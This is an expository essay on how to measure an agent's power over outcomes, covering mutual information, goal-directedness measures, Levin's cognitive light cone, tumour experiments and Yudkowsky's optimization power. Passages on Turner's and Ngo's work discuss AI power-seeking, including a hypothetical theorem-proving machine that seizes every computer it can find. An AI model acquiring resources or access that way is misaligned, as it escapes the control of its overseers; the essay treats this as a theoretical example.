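# Measuring an agent's power over outcomes: the reach, durability and variety of its goals

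## What a measure of an agent's power has to capture

In the theory of agency, an agent's power is its ability to influence which outcomes occur. An agent can have power without using it, as when someone could open a valve but leaves it shut. Agents differ widely in power. A bacterium alters the chemistry of a drop of water for a few minutes, while a government can divert a river for centuries. Researchers in biology, political theory, information theory and reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from rewards) have proposed ways to quantify these differences. Their proposals conflict, partly because "power" covers several abilities, and an agent can have some without the others.

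### Agents, outcomes and goals

An agent is a system that selects actions and thereby influences what happens. On the standard conception in philosophy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* presents it, an agent must be able to act intentionally, though some philosophers also recognise a "minimal agency" that requires no beliefs or desires. Computer scientists add other requirements, but *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from that field and finds that all of them include a causal effect on an environment. Of these requirements, a measure of power needs only the causal effect.

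Suppose a small pumping station has a gate, a lamp and a pump, each either on or off. A state is a description of the station at one moment, such as gate on, lamp off, pump on. An action is something the agent does, such as pressing the lamp's switch. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, for instance "if the gate is off, stop the pump". An outcome is a way things can turn out, described at a stated level of detail. Recording only the three devices gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes, and recording the water level as well would give many more.

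A goal is a set of outcomes that count as success. "The lamp is on" is a set of four outcomes, and "everything is off" is a set of one. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines goals this way, as sets of states, for a measure of human power. Some goals also cover how an outcome is reached, such as "never run the pump while the gate is off". *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) points out that these goals fit the same definition once each state includes the history that led to it.

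Time affects measured power through the horizon and the discount factor. The horizon is the number of time steps over which influence counts. If the pump takes five hours to fill a basin and each step is an hour, a full basin looks out of reach with a horizon of two but not with a horizon of six. The discount factor has a more gradual effect. It is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies value once for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.8, a goal reached after three steps counts for 0.8³ = 0.512 of the same goal reached at once. With 0.99, it counts for about 0.97. Two observers who agree on everything the pump does can still disagree about its owner's power if one discounts more steeply.

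### Probabilities and bits

Most agents can change how likely an outcome is but can't guarantee it. A probability distribution over outcomes gives each outcome a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. For example, a loose switch might leave the lamp on with probability 0.9 and off with probability 0.1. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of these distributions. A destroyed agent is the limiting case, since it has only one distribution left, the one the world produces without it.

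The usual unit for power is the bit, a base-2 logarithmic unit. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, explain it through elimination. A fact that rules out half of the probability gives 1 bit of information, and learning that an outcome of probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits. An outcome of probability 1/8 gives 3 bits, one for each halving. Entropy, H = Σ p log₂(1/p), is the average number of bits over all outcomes and measures how uncertain an observer is before looking. If an urn holds marbles of four colours, drawn with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. If the four colours are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four outcomes.

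Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is written I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose a lift serves four floors and a rider presses each of the four buttons equally often. Someone who doesn't know which button was pressed has 2 bits of uncertainty about where the lift will stop. If the lift works, knowing the button removes all of that uncertainty, so button and floor share 2 bits. If worn wiring makes buttons 1 and 2 lead to floor 1 or 2 at random, and buttons 3 and 4 to floor 3 or 4, knowing the button leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so button and floor share 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If the buttons do nothing, button and floor share 0 bits.

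Bits can therefore express control as well as knowledge. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) assigns 0 bits of control to an agent whose actions change nothing, and log₂ N bits to an agent with perfect control over N distinguishable states. Heitzig and Potham reach the same figure starting from goals instead of signals. An agent that can pick any one of k goals and be sure of attaining it has log₂ k bits of power. Free choice among the station's eight outcomes is 3 bits by either measure, and each further independent switch would double the number of outcomes and add 1 bit.

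But mutual information doesn't measure whether people get what they want. Suppose a mechanic rewires the working lift so that button 1 leads to floor 2, button 2 to floor 3, button 3 to floor 4 and button 4 to floor 1. Button and floor still share 2 bits, but a rider who trusts the labels never reaches the floor they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that changing which goal leads to which outcome can leave the mutual information between a person's goal and the events that follow unchanged, while every chance of success drops to zero. A rider who knows the new wiring can still reach any floor, so whether the mechanic has taken power away from the riders seems to depend on what they know.

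### Power, purpose and intelligence

An older definition, from the political theorist Brian Barry (quoted in *power and luck*, 2012), takes power to be a person's "ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been" in the direction the person desires. This definition distinguishes power from luck, since a farmer who wants rain and gets it has changed nothing. It also makes power depend on what the person wants. Tarsney finds the everyday word "power" ambiguous on this point, and argues that a notion of power meant for predicting agents with unknown goals should not depend on those goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, likewise define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Under such a definition, an ability the agent would never want to use can raise its score.

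Goal-directedness is another distinct property. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes "maximum entropy goal-directedness", which measures how much it helps to predict a system's behaviour if we assume the system pursues a given goal. The goal is expressed as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. For every level of expected utility the system can achieve, the method takes the most random policy that achieves it. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the actual behaviour than a uniformly random guess does. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or its right. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 in units of the natural logarithm (about 0.28 bits), and if it always does so, it scores 0.69 (about 1 bit). A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because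 the cheese's position predicts its movements just as well.

If a faulty trapdoor in front of the cheese means that a mouse running toward it gets it only one time in a hundred, a mouse that always runs toward it still scores the full bit, because that is still the uniquely best policy and the measure does not change when the stakes shrink. This mouse is strongly goal-directed but has almost no power to get the cheese. (MacDermott and colleagues prove that no system is goal-directed toward something it cannot affect, so the score falls to zero if the chance is exactly zero.) The opposite case is a controller that operates every floodgate on a large dam and picks each setting uniformly at random. It has no goal-directedness toward anything, but it has a great deal of power, because a different policy using the same controls could produce almost any water level downstream.

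*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) separates purpose from ability by dividing an agent's improvement over random behaviour by the improvement it would show if it made full use of its capabilities. Suppose random stacking gives a tower of 15 centimetres on average, an agent's full ability would give 18, and the agent actually builds 17. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or two thirds. Even a clumsy agent scores 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has. In the paper's tests in spring 2025, most language models estimated the height of a block reasonably well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in a larger one.

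*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues, against both proposals, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This objection is weaker against measures of power, which need not attribute any particular goal to the agent. It still partly applies, because somebody has to choose the goal family, the list of possible goals that a measure counts or averages over.

Intelligence, roughly the skill of finding means to an end, is one source of power among several. Turner and colleagues observe that a physically restrained person has little power because most goals become harder to pursue, yet the person is just as intelligent as before. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute them. They stress that the same underlying model can have very different effects depending on the tools and surroundings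 that people give it. In political theory, Peter Morriss describes a similar confusion, the "vehicle fallacy" of reducing power to the resources that carry it, though Keith Dowding replies that this is no fallacy if one measures the resources in the right way.

Intelligence still affects the score, because any measure of power depends on an assumption about how well the agent chooses. Turner and colleagues assume perfect choice, so the power of a position is what an ideal agent could achieve from it. Heitzig and Potham use a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, so confusion can reduce a person's power just as a locked door can.

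### Reach, durability, variety and paths

Influence over outcomes has at least four aspects, and the proposals differ in which they measure. Reach is how much of the world an agent's goals or effects cover, and how far away they extend. Durability is how long its goals, effects or abilities last. Variety is how many goals the agent could attain and how much those goals differ. The fourth aspect is the number of paths, or sequences of actions and events, that lead to a goal.

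Reach, durability and variety are distinct, and an agent can have plenty of one and almost none of another. A radio operator whose transmitter sends a single fixed signal can reach a continent, but only with that signal. A mason who carves an inscription affects a square metre of stone, perhaps for two thousand years. A cook in a well-stocked kitchen can make hundreds of different dishes, but the choice hardly matters by the next morning. A mountain guide who knows nine trails to one hut has a single goal and can still reach it if snow closes eight of them.

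The paths an agent can take to a goal matter especially to people who study living things. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) adopts the philosopher Ernest Nagel's idea that all goal-directed phenomena share two features, persistence and plasticity. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to find that course from different starting points. An organism can gain in both without being able to attain any new goals.

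Combining the aspects into a single grade loses these differences. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's causal impact from "minor", which typically means local, temporary and narrow in scope, up to "comprehensive". The mason's effect is local but close to permanent, so it has no obvious place on this scale. They then combine impact with the kind of environment the agent operates in to grade its efficacy from 0 to 5. An agent with constrained influence in the physical world and an agent with comprehensive control of a simulation both score 3. They offer these grades as heuristics for governance, and the grades may work well enough for that purpose, but we can learn little about the power of two such different agents from a score they share.

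### The two keepers

The conflict between aspects already appears in a case small enough to work out by hand. Two keepers can run the pumping station, and each of them chooses a setting once. Keeper A sets the gate and the lamp without fail, but has no control over the pump, which follows the toss of a fair coin. Keeper B sets all three devices, and each device ends up as B chose with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Their chances of success depend on the goal:

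| Goal | Keeper A | Keeper B |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 1 | 0.9 |
| Gate on and lamp off | 1 | 0.9² = 0.81 |
| Pump on | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All three on | 0.5 | 0.9³ = 0.729 |

Keeper A always controls the gate and the lamp successfully but cannot control the pump. Keeper B can control all three, but gets at least one wrong about 27% of the time. The proposed measures differ on which keeper has more power because they weight certainty and range of choice differently.

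## The size of an agent's goals in space and time

The table of the two keepers compares their chances of success at goals that somebody else listed. Agents can also be compared by how far their own goals extend. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin proposed comparing agents of every kind, from bacteria to robots, by the region of space and time that their goals cover. He calls the boundary of this region the agent's cognitive light cone. A goal here is what engineers call a set point, a state that a feedback system acts to restore whenever the system drifts from it. A cell that keeps its salt concentration within a certain range has a goal in this sense, without needing to be aware of it.

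### Drawing the cone

The vertical axis of Levin's diagram is time, with the present in the middle, the remembered past below it and the anticipated future above. The horizontal axis represents all three dimensions of space as distance from the agent. The cone is the outline around the most distant events that the agent "can measure and attempts to regulate in its goal-directed activity".

A bacterium's goals cover very little space and time. It manages the sugar concentration around it, and it moves toward more sugar by comparing what it senses now with what it sensed a moment ago. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, put the goals of single cells at a scale of microns, with minutes of memory and anticipation. A dog's goals cover a much wider area, but dogs remember a good deal and plan very little, so their reach extends further into the past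 than into the future. For a person, Levin suggests about a hundred years of memory, decades of anticipation and distances that can span the planet. Pezzulo and Levin add that a person can buy sugar for a cake but also work to stabilise food prices over the coming century, a goal that extends beyond the person's own lifetime.

The name comes from physics, but the resemblance is loose. In relativity, the future light cone of an event contains everything that a signal from it could reach without travelling faster than light. That cone widens at the same rate for everyone and never closes, whereas Levin's outline has a different shape for each agent and ends where the agent's concern ends. A person can care about what happens this evening on a planet four light-years away, although nothing they do can affect that planet for four years.

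*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, draws two cones for each agent. The physical light cone contains the states the agent could reach, and the "Care light cone" contains the states it cares about. A state can lie in either cone without lying in the other.

### From cells to tissues, and back

Levin uses the cone to argue that cells come to pursue larger goals when they join into tissues. A cell on its own senses only the conditions at its surface, so it can regulate only those. Neighbouring cells can connect through gap junctions, channels that let ions and small molecules pass directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. Doctor and colleagues give the example of a burst of calcium after an injury. Once the calcium has spread, a cell can't tell whether it or its neighbour was injured, because nothing in the calcium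 shows which cell it came from. All the connected cells then respond to the same event, and together they can detect and correct things much larger than any one of them.

Evidence that tissues have such large set points comes from repair and development. An axolotl (a kind of salamander) regrows a lost limb, and growth stops when the limb is complete. In newts, a ring of eight to ten cells normally forms the wall of a kidney tubule. When experimenters make the cells abnormally large, fewer cells build a tubule of the same size, and in the extreme case a single cell bends around the hollow middle. No single cell normally spans the tubule, so whatever keeps the tubule's width constant must work on a larger scale than the cell.

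Levin describes cancer as the reverse process. A cell that loses its electrical connections no longer receives information about the organ it belongs to, and it treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. Its goals shrink in space from an organ to one cell. They also shrink in time, because healthy cells maintain a body for up to a century, while a tumour may kill its host, and itself, within a year. Levin stresses that the cancer cell is no more selfish than before, but its "self" has become smaller. If he is right, cutting communication between cells should help to cause tumours and restoring it should help to prevent them, which biologists can test.

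### The experiments on tadpoles

Most of the supporting experiments from Levin's group change the voltage across cell membranes. According to *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression*, this voltage is about −60 millivolts in normal human breast cells and about −13 in breast cancer cells from patients. Depolarization moves the voltage toward zero, and hyperpolarization makes it more negative. Levin reports that depolarizing one group of cells in tadpoles with no genetic damage was enough to turn normal pigment cells metastatic.

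Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, tried to prevent tumours in frog embryos from a distance. At the 16-cell stage, they injected one cell with genetic instructions for a cancer-causing protein and a distant cell with instructions for a channel that hyperpolarizes membranes. Compared with embryos that received only the cancer gene, 29% fewer of these embryos developed tumour-like growths when one cancer gene was used, and 35% or 39% fewer when another was used (the paper gives both figures). Each treatment group had at least 225 embryos. The cancer-causing protein was often plentiful in embryos that had no visible growth.

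Distant cells therefore influence whether a tumour forms, as Levin's account requires. But Chernet and Levin propose a chemical mechanism that explains this influence without referring to goals. In their model, the voltage of the host's cells affects the movement of butyrate, a substance that bacteria in the tadpole probably produce, and butyrate slows cell division by inhibiting an enzyme that regulates genes.

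Chernet, Adams and colleagues (2016) later gave the cells carrying the cancer gene themselves a light-activated channel or pump that hyperpolarizes them (*Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*). A day of light pulses reduced the number of embryos with tumours by 32% with the pump and 31% with the channel. When the experimenters applied the light only after tumours had formed, 31% more embryos lost them than without light.

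A direct test of gap junctions went against the simple prediction that isolating cells from their neighbours causes cancer. Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015), in *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, injected frog embryos with a cancer gene and a dye small enough to pass through gap junctions. In all five embryos checked, the dye had spread from the tumour into the tissue around it, so these tumours were not isolated from their hosts. The researchers then blocked gap junctions in other embryos, which should have made tumours more common if isolation causes cancer. Instead, the incidence fell by 6.6% when the block was on the tumour's side of the embryo, 5.8% when it covered the whole embryo and 15.8% when it was on the opposite side. Adding gap junctions away from the tumour, or throughout the embryo, raised the incidence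 by 6.4 to 11.4%.

Other results fit the prediction better. The same paper cites a finding that mice lacking one gap-junction protein develop liver tumours 25 times as often as normal mice. Voltage also has different effects in different tissues. *The Bioelectric Code*, a review, describes how depolarized areas in bisected flatworms grew into extra heads rather than tumours. The experiments make a good case that electrical signals help to control growth across a whole body. They are weaker evidence for the cone because none of them measures the extent of a cell's goals. Someone could accept all the tumour counts and still doubt that a tumour is a group of cells with shrunken goals.

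### One size or several dimensions

Nobody has located the edge of the cone, even for familiar animals. Levin remarks alongside his diagram that a dog can't care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. In the text of the same paper he suggests the adjacent town and next month, and Doctor and colleagues suggest 100 miles and two months. These can all be true, because they are examples of things beyond a dog's concern, but they barely narrow down where the boundary is. Levin calls the diagram "semi-quantitative" and recommends filling it in with behavioural data from real organisms and AI systems.

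The size of an agent's region depends on how its outline is converted into a number, and better data would not settle which method to use. Levin describes the region as a volume in space and time but draws it as an area, with space reduced to one axis, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a gardener cares about everything within 10 metres for the next 50 years (about 18,250 days), and a balloonist cares about everything within 10 kilometres for one day. If we multiply radius by time, as in the drawing, the gardener scores 10 × 18,250 = 182,500 metre-days and the balloonist scores 10,000, so the gardener's region is about 18 times as large. If we use the volume of space, which grows with the cube of the radius, the gardener scores 10³ × 18,250, or about 18 million, and the balloonist scores 10,000³ × 1, or a trillion, so the balloonist's region is about 55,000 times as large.

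Pezzulo and Levin's restatement makes it even harder to justify giving an agent's goals a single size. They call the two-axis picture a useful approximation and say that the cone "should be understood as a multidimensional construct". Besides range in space and depth in time, its dimensions include the complexity of the agent's goals, the diversity of its means of reaching them, the structure of the problems it faces and the range of other beings it cares about. These dimensions need not increase or decrease together. Pezzulo and Levin suggest, for example, that a honey bee can navigate over a large area but has little depth in time.

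The restatement is more accurate about bees, but it loses the simple comparison that made the original idea attractive. One agent's cone is clearly larger than another's only if it is at least as large on every dimension and larger on one. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how many kilometres are worth a year, or how many extra methods are worth a kilometre, and Pezzulo and Levin propose no way to convert between them. The new list also mixes properties that should be measured separately, because the diversity of means concerns the paths to a goal and not the goal's extent.

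This version also drops any suggestion that a bigger cone is always better. Cones can contract, fragment, overlap or become incompatible, and contracting is sometimes an intelligent response to new circumstances. In this account, cancer cells can still pursue local goals, but the scale at which cells coordinate changes. This is easier to reconcile with tumours that stay connected to their hosts, because a connected cell can still fail to coordinate.

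### What makes a goal large-scale

AI safety researcher Richard Ngo treats scale as one of six traits that make a system goal-directed. The other five are understanding that it is part of the world, considering long plans, judging plans by their outcomes, working as a unit toward one plan, and adapting the plan when circumstances change. Each trait comes in degrees, and a system can have much of one and little of another. Ngo defines scale as a plan's expected effects over large distances and long times sometimes changing the agent's choices. This is easier to test than Levin's boundary, at least in principle, because an experimenter can alter a distant consequence and see whether the choice changes. A critic pointed out that this definition covers both a system that gives weight to the distant future once and one that gives weight to almost nothing else.

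Scale is also distinct from complexity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI agents' goals by complexity, from a single goal that the agent can pursue directly up to "unbounded", and note that complex goals take longer to describe. A large goal can have a short description, such as "paint the Moon black", while the plan for something as small as a mechanical watch can fill many pages.

Money, influence and survival help with many goals, which gives agents a reason to seek power, but Ngo argues that this reason applies only to agents whose goals are large enough to benefit. One objection is that small goals can benefit too. A machine whose only goal is to prove one theorem might take over every computer it can find to do so. In reply, Ngo conceded that "large-scale" may be the wrong term, because the property depends partly on how the agent thinks about its goal. Most people who want a coffee don't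 order ten in case nine fail to arrive, even if that would raise their chance of getting one by 1%, because they understand the goal within an ordinary context. An agent that ignores the context could pursue the same coffee without limit. Another participant in the discussion thought that an agent that respects the context and one that ignores it have the same goal but differ in their degree of agency.

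Under either description, the content of a goal does not determine how much influence it requires. The theorem-prover shows that a small goal can require a great deal, but a goal with a wide reach can also require very little. Someone who wants nobody on Earth ever to read a certain letter can burn the only copy, even though that goal concerns billions of people and has no end date. The letter-burner's cone is large if we count everyone the goal refers to, but small if we count only the fireplace where the person acts.

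### Wanting and controlling

The cone leaves out how well an agent can achieve its goals, as the two keepers show. Suppose that both want the gate, the lamp and the pump to be set correctly tonight and care about nothing else. Their goals cover the same building for the same few hours, so their cones are identical, even though Keeper A has no control over the pump and Keeper B often sets a device incorrectly. Now suppose that A begins to care about what happens to the farms downstream over the next ten years. A's cone grows by many kilometres and a decade, but A's chances in the table do not change.

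It isn't clear whether the pump lies inside A's cone. For Doctor and colleagues, caring about a state is enough to put it inside the Care light cone. But they also describe the area of concern as things an agent is "willing and able to spend energy to monitor and control", which would leave the pump out. Under Levin's 2019 definition, the pump is inside only if A measures it and tries to regulate it, which A does if it watches the pump and keeps pressing a dead switch.

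In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) choose the reading on which an agent pursues a goal if it acts to achieve it, whether or not it succeeds or even could succeed. A human embryo has the goal of forming a child even if it miscarries, and a political organisation can promote a just society that it will never fully bring about. On this reading, the keepers are no objection to the cone, because the cone describes what an agent works toward, not what it can achieve. For the same reason, the cone doesn't measure power. The overlap of Doctor and colleagues' two cones, which contains the states an agent both cares about and could reach, comes closer to measuring power. But it gives no probabilities, so it can't distinguish a switch that always works from one that works nine times in ten.

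An agent with a larger cone can be less successful at achieving its goals. Levin observes that a fish can usually achieve its goal of survival because it looks only a short time ahead and usually survives that long. People can look further ahead, and they know that they will eventually die. Agents' combined effects can also extend further than their individual goals. Ngo notes that humans came to dominate the planet without anyone planning over centuries, as many individuals each tried to extend their own influence a little. The result covered the whole Earth and lasted for millennia, but it was not a goal of almost anyone who helped to bring it about.

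### Inferring goals from behaviour

If the cone measures only goals, someone still has to identify those goals, which Levin admits is difficult, especially for unfamiliar organisms. An experimenter could disturb something at a chosen distance and see whether the agent acts to correct it. If it does, the disturbed state probably lies inside its cone. Inaction is harder to interpret, because the agent may not care, may not know about the disturbance, or may be unable to respond. For example, a dog that ignores a flood forecast may care about its house but not understand the forecast.

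The lower half of the diagram represents memory, which raises another doubt. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* (2025) reports that some philosophers and biologists see no irrefutable evidence that "memory" in organisms without neurons resembles what cognitive scientists call memory. If they are right, it may be a mistake to plot a bacterium's memory and a person's on the same axis.

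Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, raise a problem with the time axis. They point out that it is equally legitimate to describe a cheetah's goal as catching prey or as producing offspring, although the two take very different lengths of time. Doctor and colleagues would draw the boundary around the biggest goal, which here is producing offspring. But bacteria also reproduce. If reproduction counts as a bacterium's goal, its cone extends beyond its own lifetime and no longer looks tiny.

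Bourrat and Barron also doubt that tissues are good candidates for having goals. They ask what would happen if someone moved an entity to a random place within its normal environment. Free-living cells, most organisms and whole beehives would carry on. A piece of tissue usually dies unless surgeons connect it to a blood supply, and a displaced organ needs even more careful connection. By this test tissues do worse than single cells, whereas Levin holds that goals grow as cells join into tissues. The conflict is less direct than it looks, because the test is about independence, and a tissue that would die on its own may still correct errors across a whole limb while part of an animal.

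Levin and Resnik answer such doubts with a practical criterion. They hold that a system has a goal whenever the methods of cybernetics or behavioural science help us to predict and control it. In their example, a stimulus during the first 24 hours led an animal to regrow a leg over the next year and a half. The experimenters did not have to direct each cell, which Levin and Resnik take as a sign that the cells were already organised around the goal of a complete leg. This is a reasonable ground for talking about goals, but it makes the cone depend on the experimenter. Levin and Resnik accept that detecting agency is fallible and depends on the observer. Two laboratories with different techniques could draw different cones for the same tissue, and could choose between them only by testing which one predicts more.

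### Organisation instead of extent

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) think this kind of criterion is too permissive. If an observer may call anything with a preferred state an agent, they argue, we can no longer distinguish standards a system generates for itself from standards a user imposes on it. A thermostat holds the temperature its owner chose, whereas a cell maintains the conditions that keep it in existence. López-Díaz and Gershenson reject Levin and Resnik's description of the thermostat as a simple agent.

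On their view, agency depends on how a system is organised, and they separate four conditions that other writers often run together:

- Autonomy: the system rebuilds the structures that make its own processes possible, as a cell replaces its enzymes and membranes.
- Goal-directedness: it tends to maintain the conditions for its own survival.
- Agency: it anticipates possible futures and adjusts its dealings with its environment accordingly.
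- Open-endedness: it can remake its means of sensing and acting, and even the standards by which it succeeds or fails.

To compare systems, López-Díaz and Gershenson start with a diagram of a complete self-producing organisation and delete relations from it to obtain weaker ones. One organisation ranks below another if it keeps only some of the other's relations. If the full diagram contains relations r, s and t, a system with r alone ranks below a system with r and s. But a system with r and s can't be ranked against one with r and t, because each has a relation the other lacks. The result is a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked, and they insist that it is not an evolutionary ladder.

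This order does not depend on extent in space and time. A power grid that keeps its frequency steady across a continent regulates a far larger region than a bacterium does, but engineers choose the frequency and replace the worn parts, while the bacterium rebuilds itself. That difference is a good reason to count the bacterium as autonomous and the grid as a tool, but it is less useful for measuring power. An engineer in the grid's control room can black out a city and a hermit cannot, although both have the same biological organisation.

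## How improbable the outcome is without the agent

One sign of the engineer's power to black out a city is how rarely the city would go dark by itself. If every light goes out on a calm night with no fault anywhere on the grid, people will suspect somebody did it on purpose. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky measured this kind of improbability in bits and called the result optimization power.

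### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

The calculation needs a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and allows ties. It also needs a baseline, which is the distribution of outcomes to expect if the agent did not act or acted by default. The optimization power is −log₂ S bits, where S is the total baseline probability of all outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one that happened. An agent that achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes gets −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, and one that achieves a result that only one random try in a million would match or beat gets about 19.9 bits.

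The sum has to include every outcome at least as good as the actual one, because any outcome is improbable if we describe it in enough detail. The exact pattern of leaves on a lawn had almost no chance of occurring, but a gardener who doesn't care about the pattern ranks all patterns equally, so the sum S is 1 and the score is 0. Because the score is a logarithm, scores for independent tasks add up. If one target has probability 1/4 and an independent one has probability 1/8, the probability of hitting both is 1/32, and the score is 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

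The two keepers can be scored against a uniform baseline, in which each of the eight settings has probability 1/8. If they want the gate and the lamp on and don't care about the pump, two of the eight settings satisfy them, so a success scores 2 bits. A failure scores 0, because every setting is at least as good as the one they got and S is therefore 1. Keeper A always succeeds and averages 2 bits, while Keeper B succeeds with probability 0.81 and averages 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 bits. If they instead want one exact setting of all three devices, a success scores 3 bits, so A averages 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 bits and B averages 0.729 × 3, or about 2.19 bits. A therefore has more optimization power for the first goal and B has more for the second.

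Part of each score is luck. If nobody works at the station and three fair coins set the devices, the first goal is still met a quarter of the time, for an average score of 0.5 bits, and the second goal averages 0.375 bits. Under Barry's definition of power, which excludes luck, the empty station would have none.

### What would have happened otherwise

Yudkowsky described the baseline in two ways that can give very different scores. His 2008 essay *Optimization* counts possible states and scores an outcome by how rarely a random choice among them would do as well. The essay's example, a Toyota Corolla, contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and hardly any arrangement of that many atoms is a working car, so the Corolla's score is extremely high. A 2026 reference page, also called *Optimization* and edited by Yudkowsky, instead uses the probabilities that would hold if no optimizer were present. Suppose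 a worker fits the last wheel to a Corolla. The finished car scores extremely high against random arrangements of atoms, but it may score close to zero against what the factory would have produced if the worker had stayed at home, because a colleague would have fitted the wheel.

Simple counting also gives absurd results if someone lists the outcomes carelessly. Suppose the list has one outcome in which the laws of physics continue to hold and a million in which they break in different ways. Anyone who prefers the first outcome then gets about 19.9 bits for doing nothing.

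A baseline of what would really have happened avoids this, but it makes the score depend on the surroundings. Suppose that when no keeper is at the station, a timer turns the lamp on with probability 0.9 and the gate on with probability 0.5, independently. The baseline probability of "gate on, lamp on" rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Keeper A's score falls from 2 bits to 1.15 and B's average from 1.62 to 0.93, although neither has lost any ability. A still scores higher than B because they share an all-or-nothing goal, but either could rank differently against a keeper at another station.

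It can also be hard to estimate how likely the outcome would be without the agent. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you are nearly certain that you will arrive, so your actual beliefs already make the arrival probable. To get a useful baseline, you would have to ignore your friend's skill and keep all your other beliefs, perhaps by imagining a random turn at every junction. One critic argued that this requires knowing in advance which part of the world is the agent, so the measure can't be used to discover agents. That is a smaller problem when we already know whose power we want to measure.

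The score compares an outcome with what would have happened without the agent. Suppose an untidy room has one chance in 2,048 of becoming tidy without a cleaning robot, and the robot tidies it. The robot scores 11 bits, however well we understand it. This answers the worry that probabilities describe an observer's ignorance, so that an observer who knew everything would give every agent a score of zero. An experimenter could estimate the robot's score by setting up the same mess many times without it, but nobody can rerun a century without a particular government. And an observer who became certain that the room would stay untidy on its own would have to give the robot an infinite score.

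### Easy presses and hard searches

Suppose an agent can press either of two buttons. One brings about the best possible world by the agent's own preferences, and the other produces a taco. If the baseline is a count of all possible worlds, pressing the first button scores far higher than pressing the second, even though both are equally easy to press.

If the baseline is instead a random press, the best world has probability 1/2, so choosing it scores 1 bit and choosing the taco scores 0. This baseline credits the agent only with the choice between the buttons, so it is better for measuring how cleverly the person acted. The earlier baseline credits the agent with everything the buttons can do. It is better for measuring how much a person could change the world, because the owner of such a button really would be powerful.

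Shane Legg, who was working on definitions of machine intelligence, raised a related objection in the discussion of Yudkowsky's earlier essay. He argued that a tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly toward it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if nothing indicates where it is. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) compared finding the number that must be added to another to reach a given total with finding true and false values that make a long logical formula true. When the tasks are set so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, success at each earns the same number of bits. But the first task is subtraction, and no known method is quick for every case of the second.

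Yudkowsky replied by distinguishing the effort a problem seems to take, the optimization power used to solve it and the intelligence of the solver. Deep Blue's programmers worked hard once and could then win chess games by pressing a button, but the program still had to steer each game to a win. Legg was not persuaded, because a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could earn a huge score without being a "powerful mind" in any reasonable sense. Both can be right, since the number of bits may measure influence over outcomes even though Legg's examples show that it is a poor measure of intelligence.

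The measure also ignores how long a search takes and the resources it uses. With unlimited time, trying every possibility always finds the best outcome and gets the highest score. A defender of the measure answered that it scores the outcome an agent achieves, so a machine that somebody will smash after a year gets nothing if it is still searching by then. The same program can therefore score differently with ten minutes than with ten years, and a score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware, electricity and available time.

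Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that simple division makes little sense, and that one should ask how output changes as each resource increases. Suppose one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but matching the second result by random guessing would take about a trillion times as many guesses as the first. Yudkowsky later agreed that the division was naive, and thought it might only be possible to rank some pairs of minds by comparing what they achieve with the same resources. A measure of power doesn't need the division, because resources are part of what makes an agent powerful.

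### Finding out what the agent prefers

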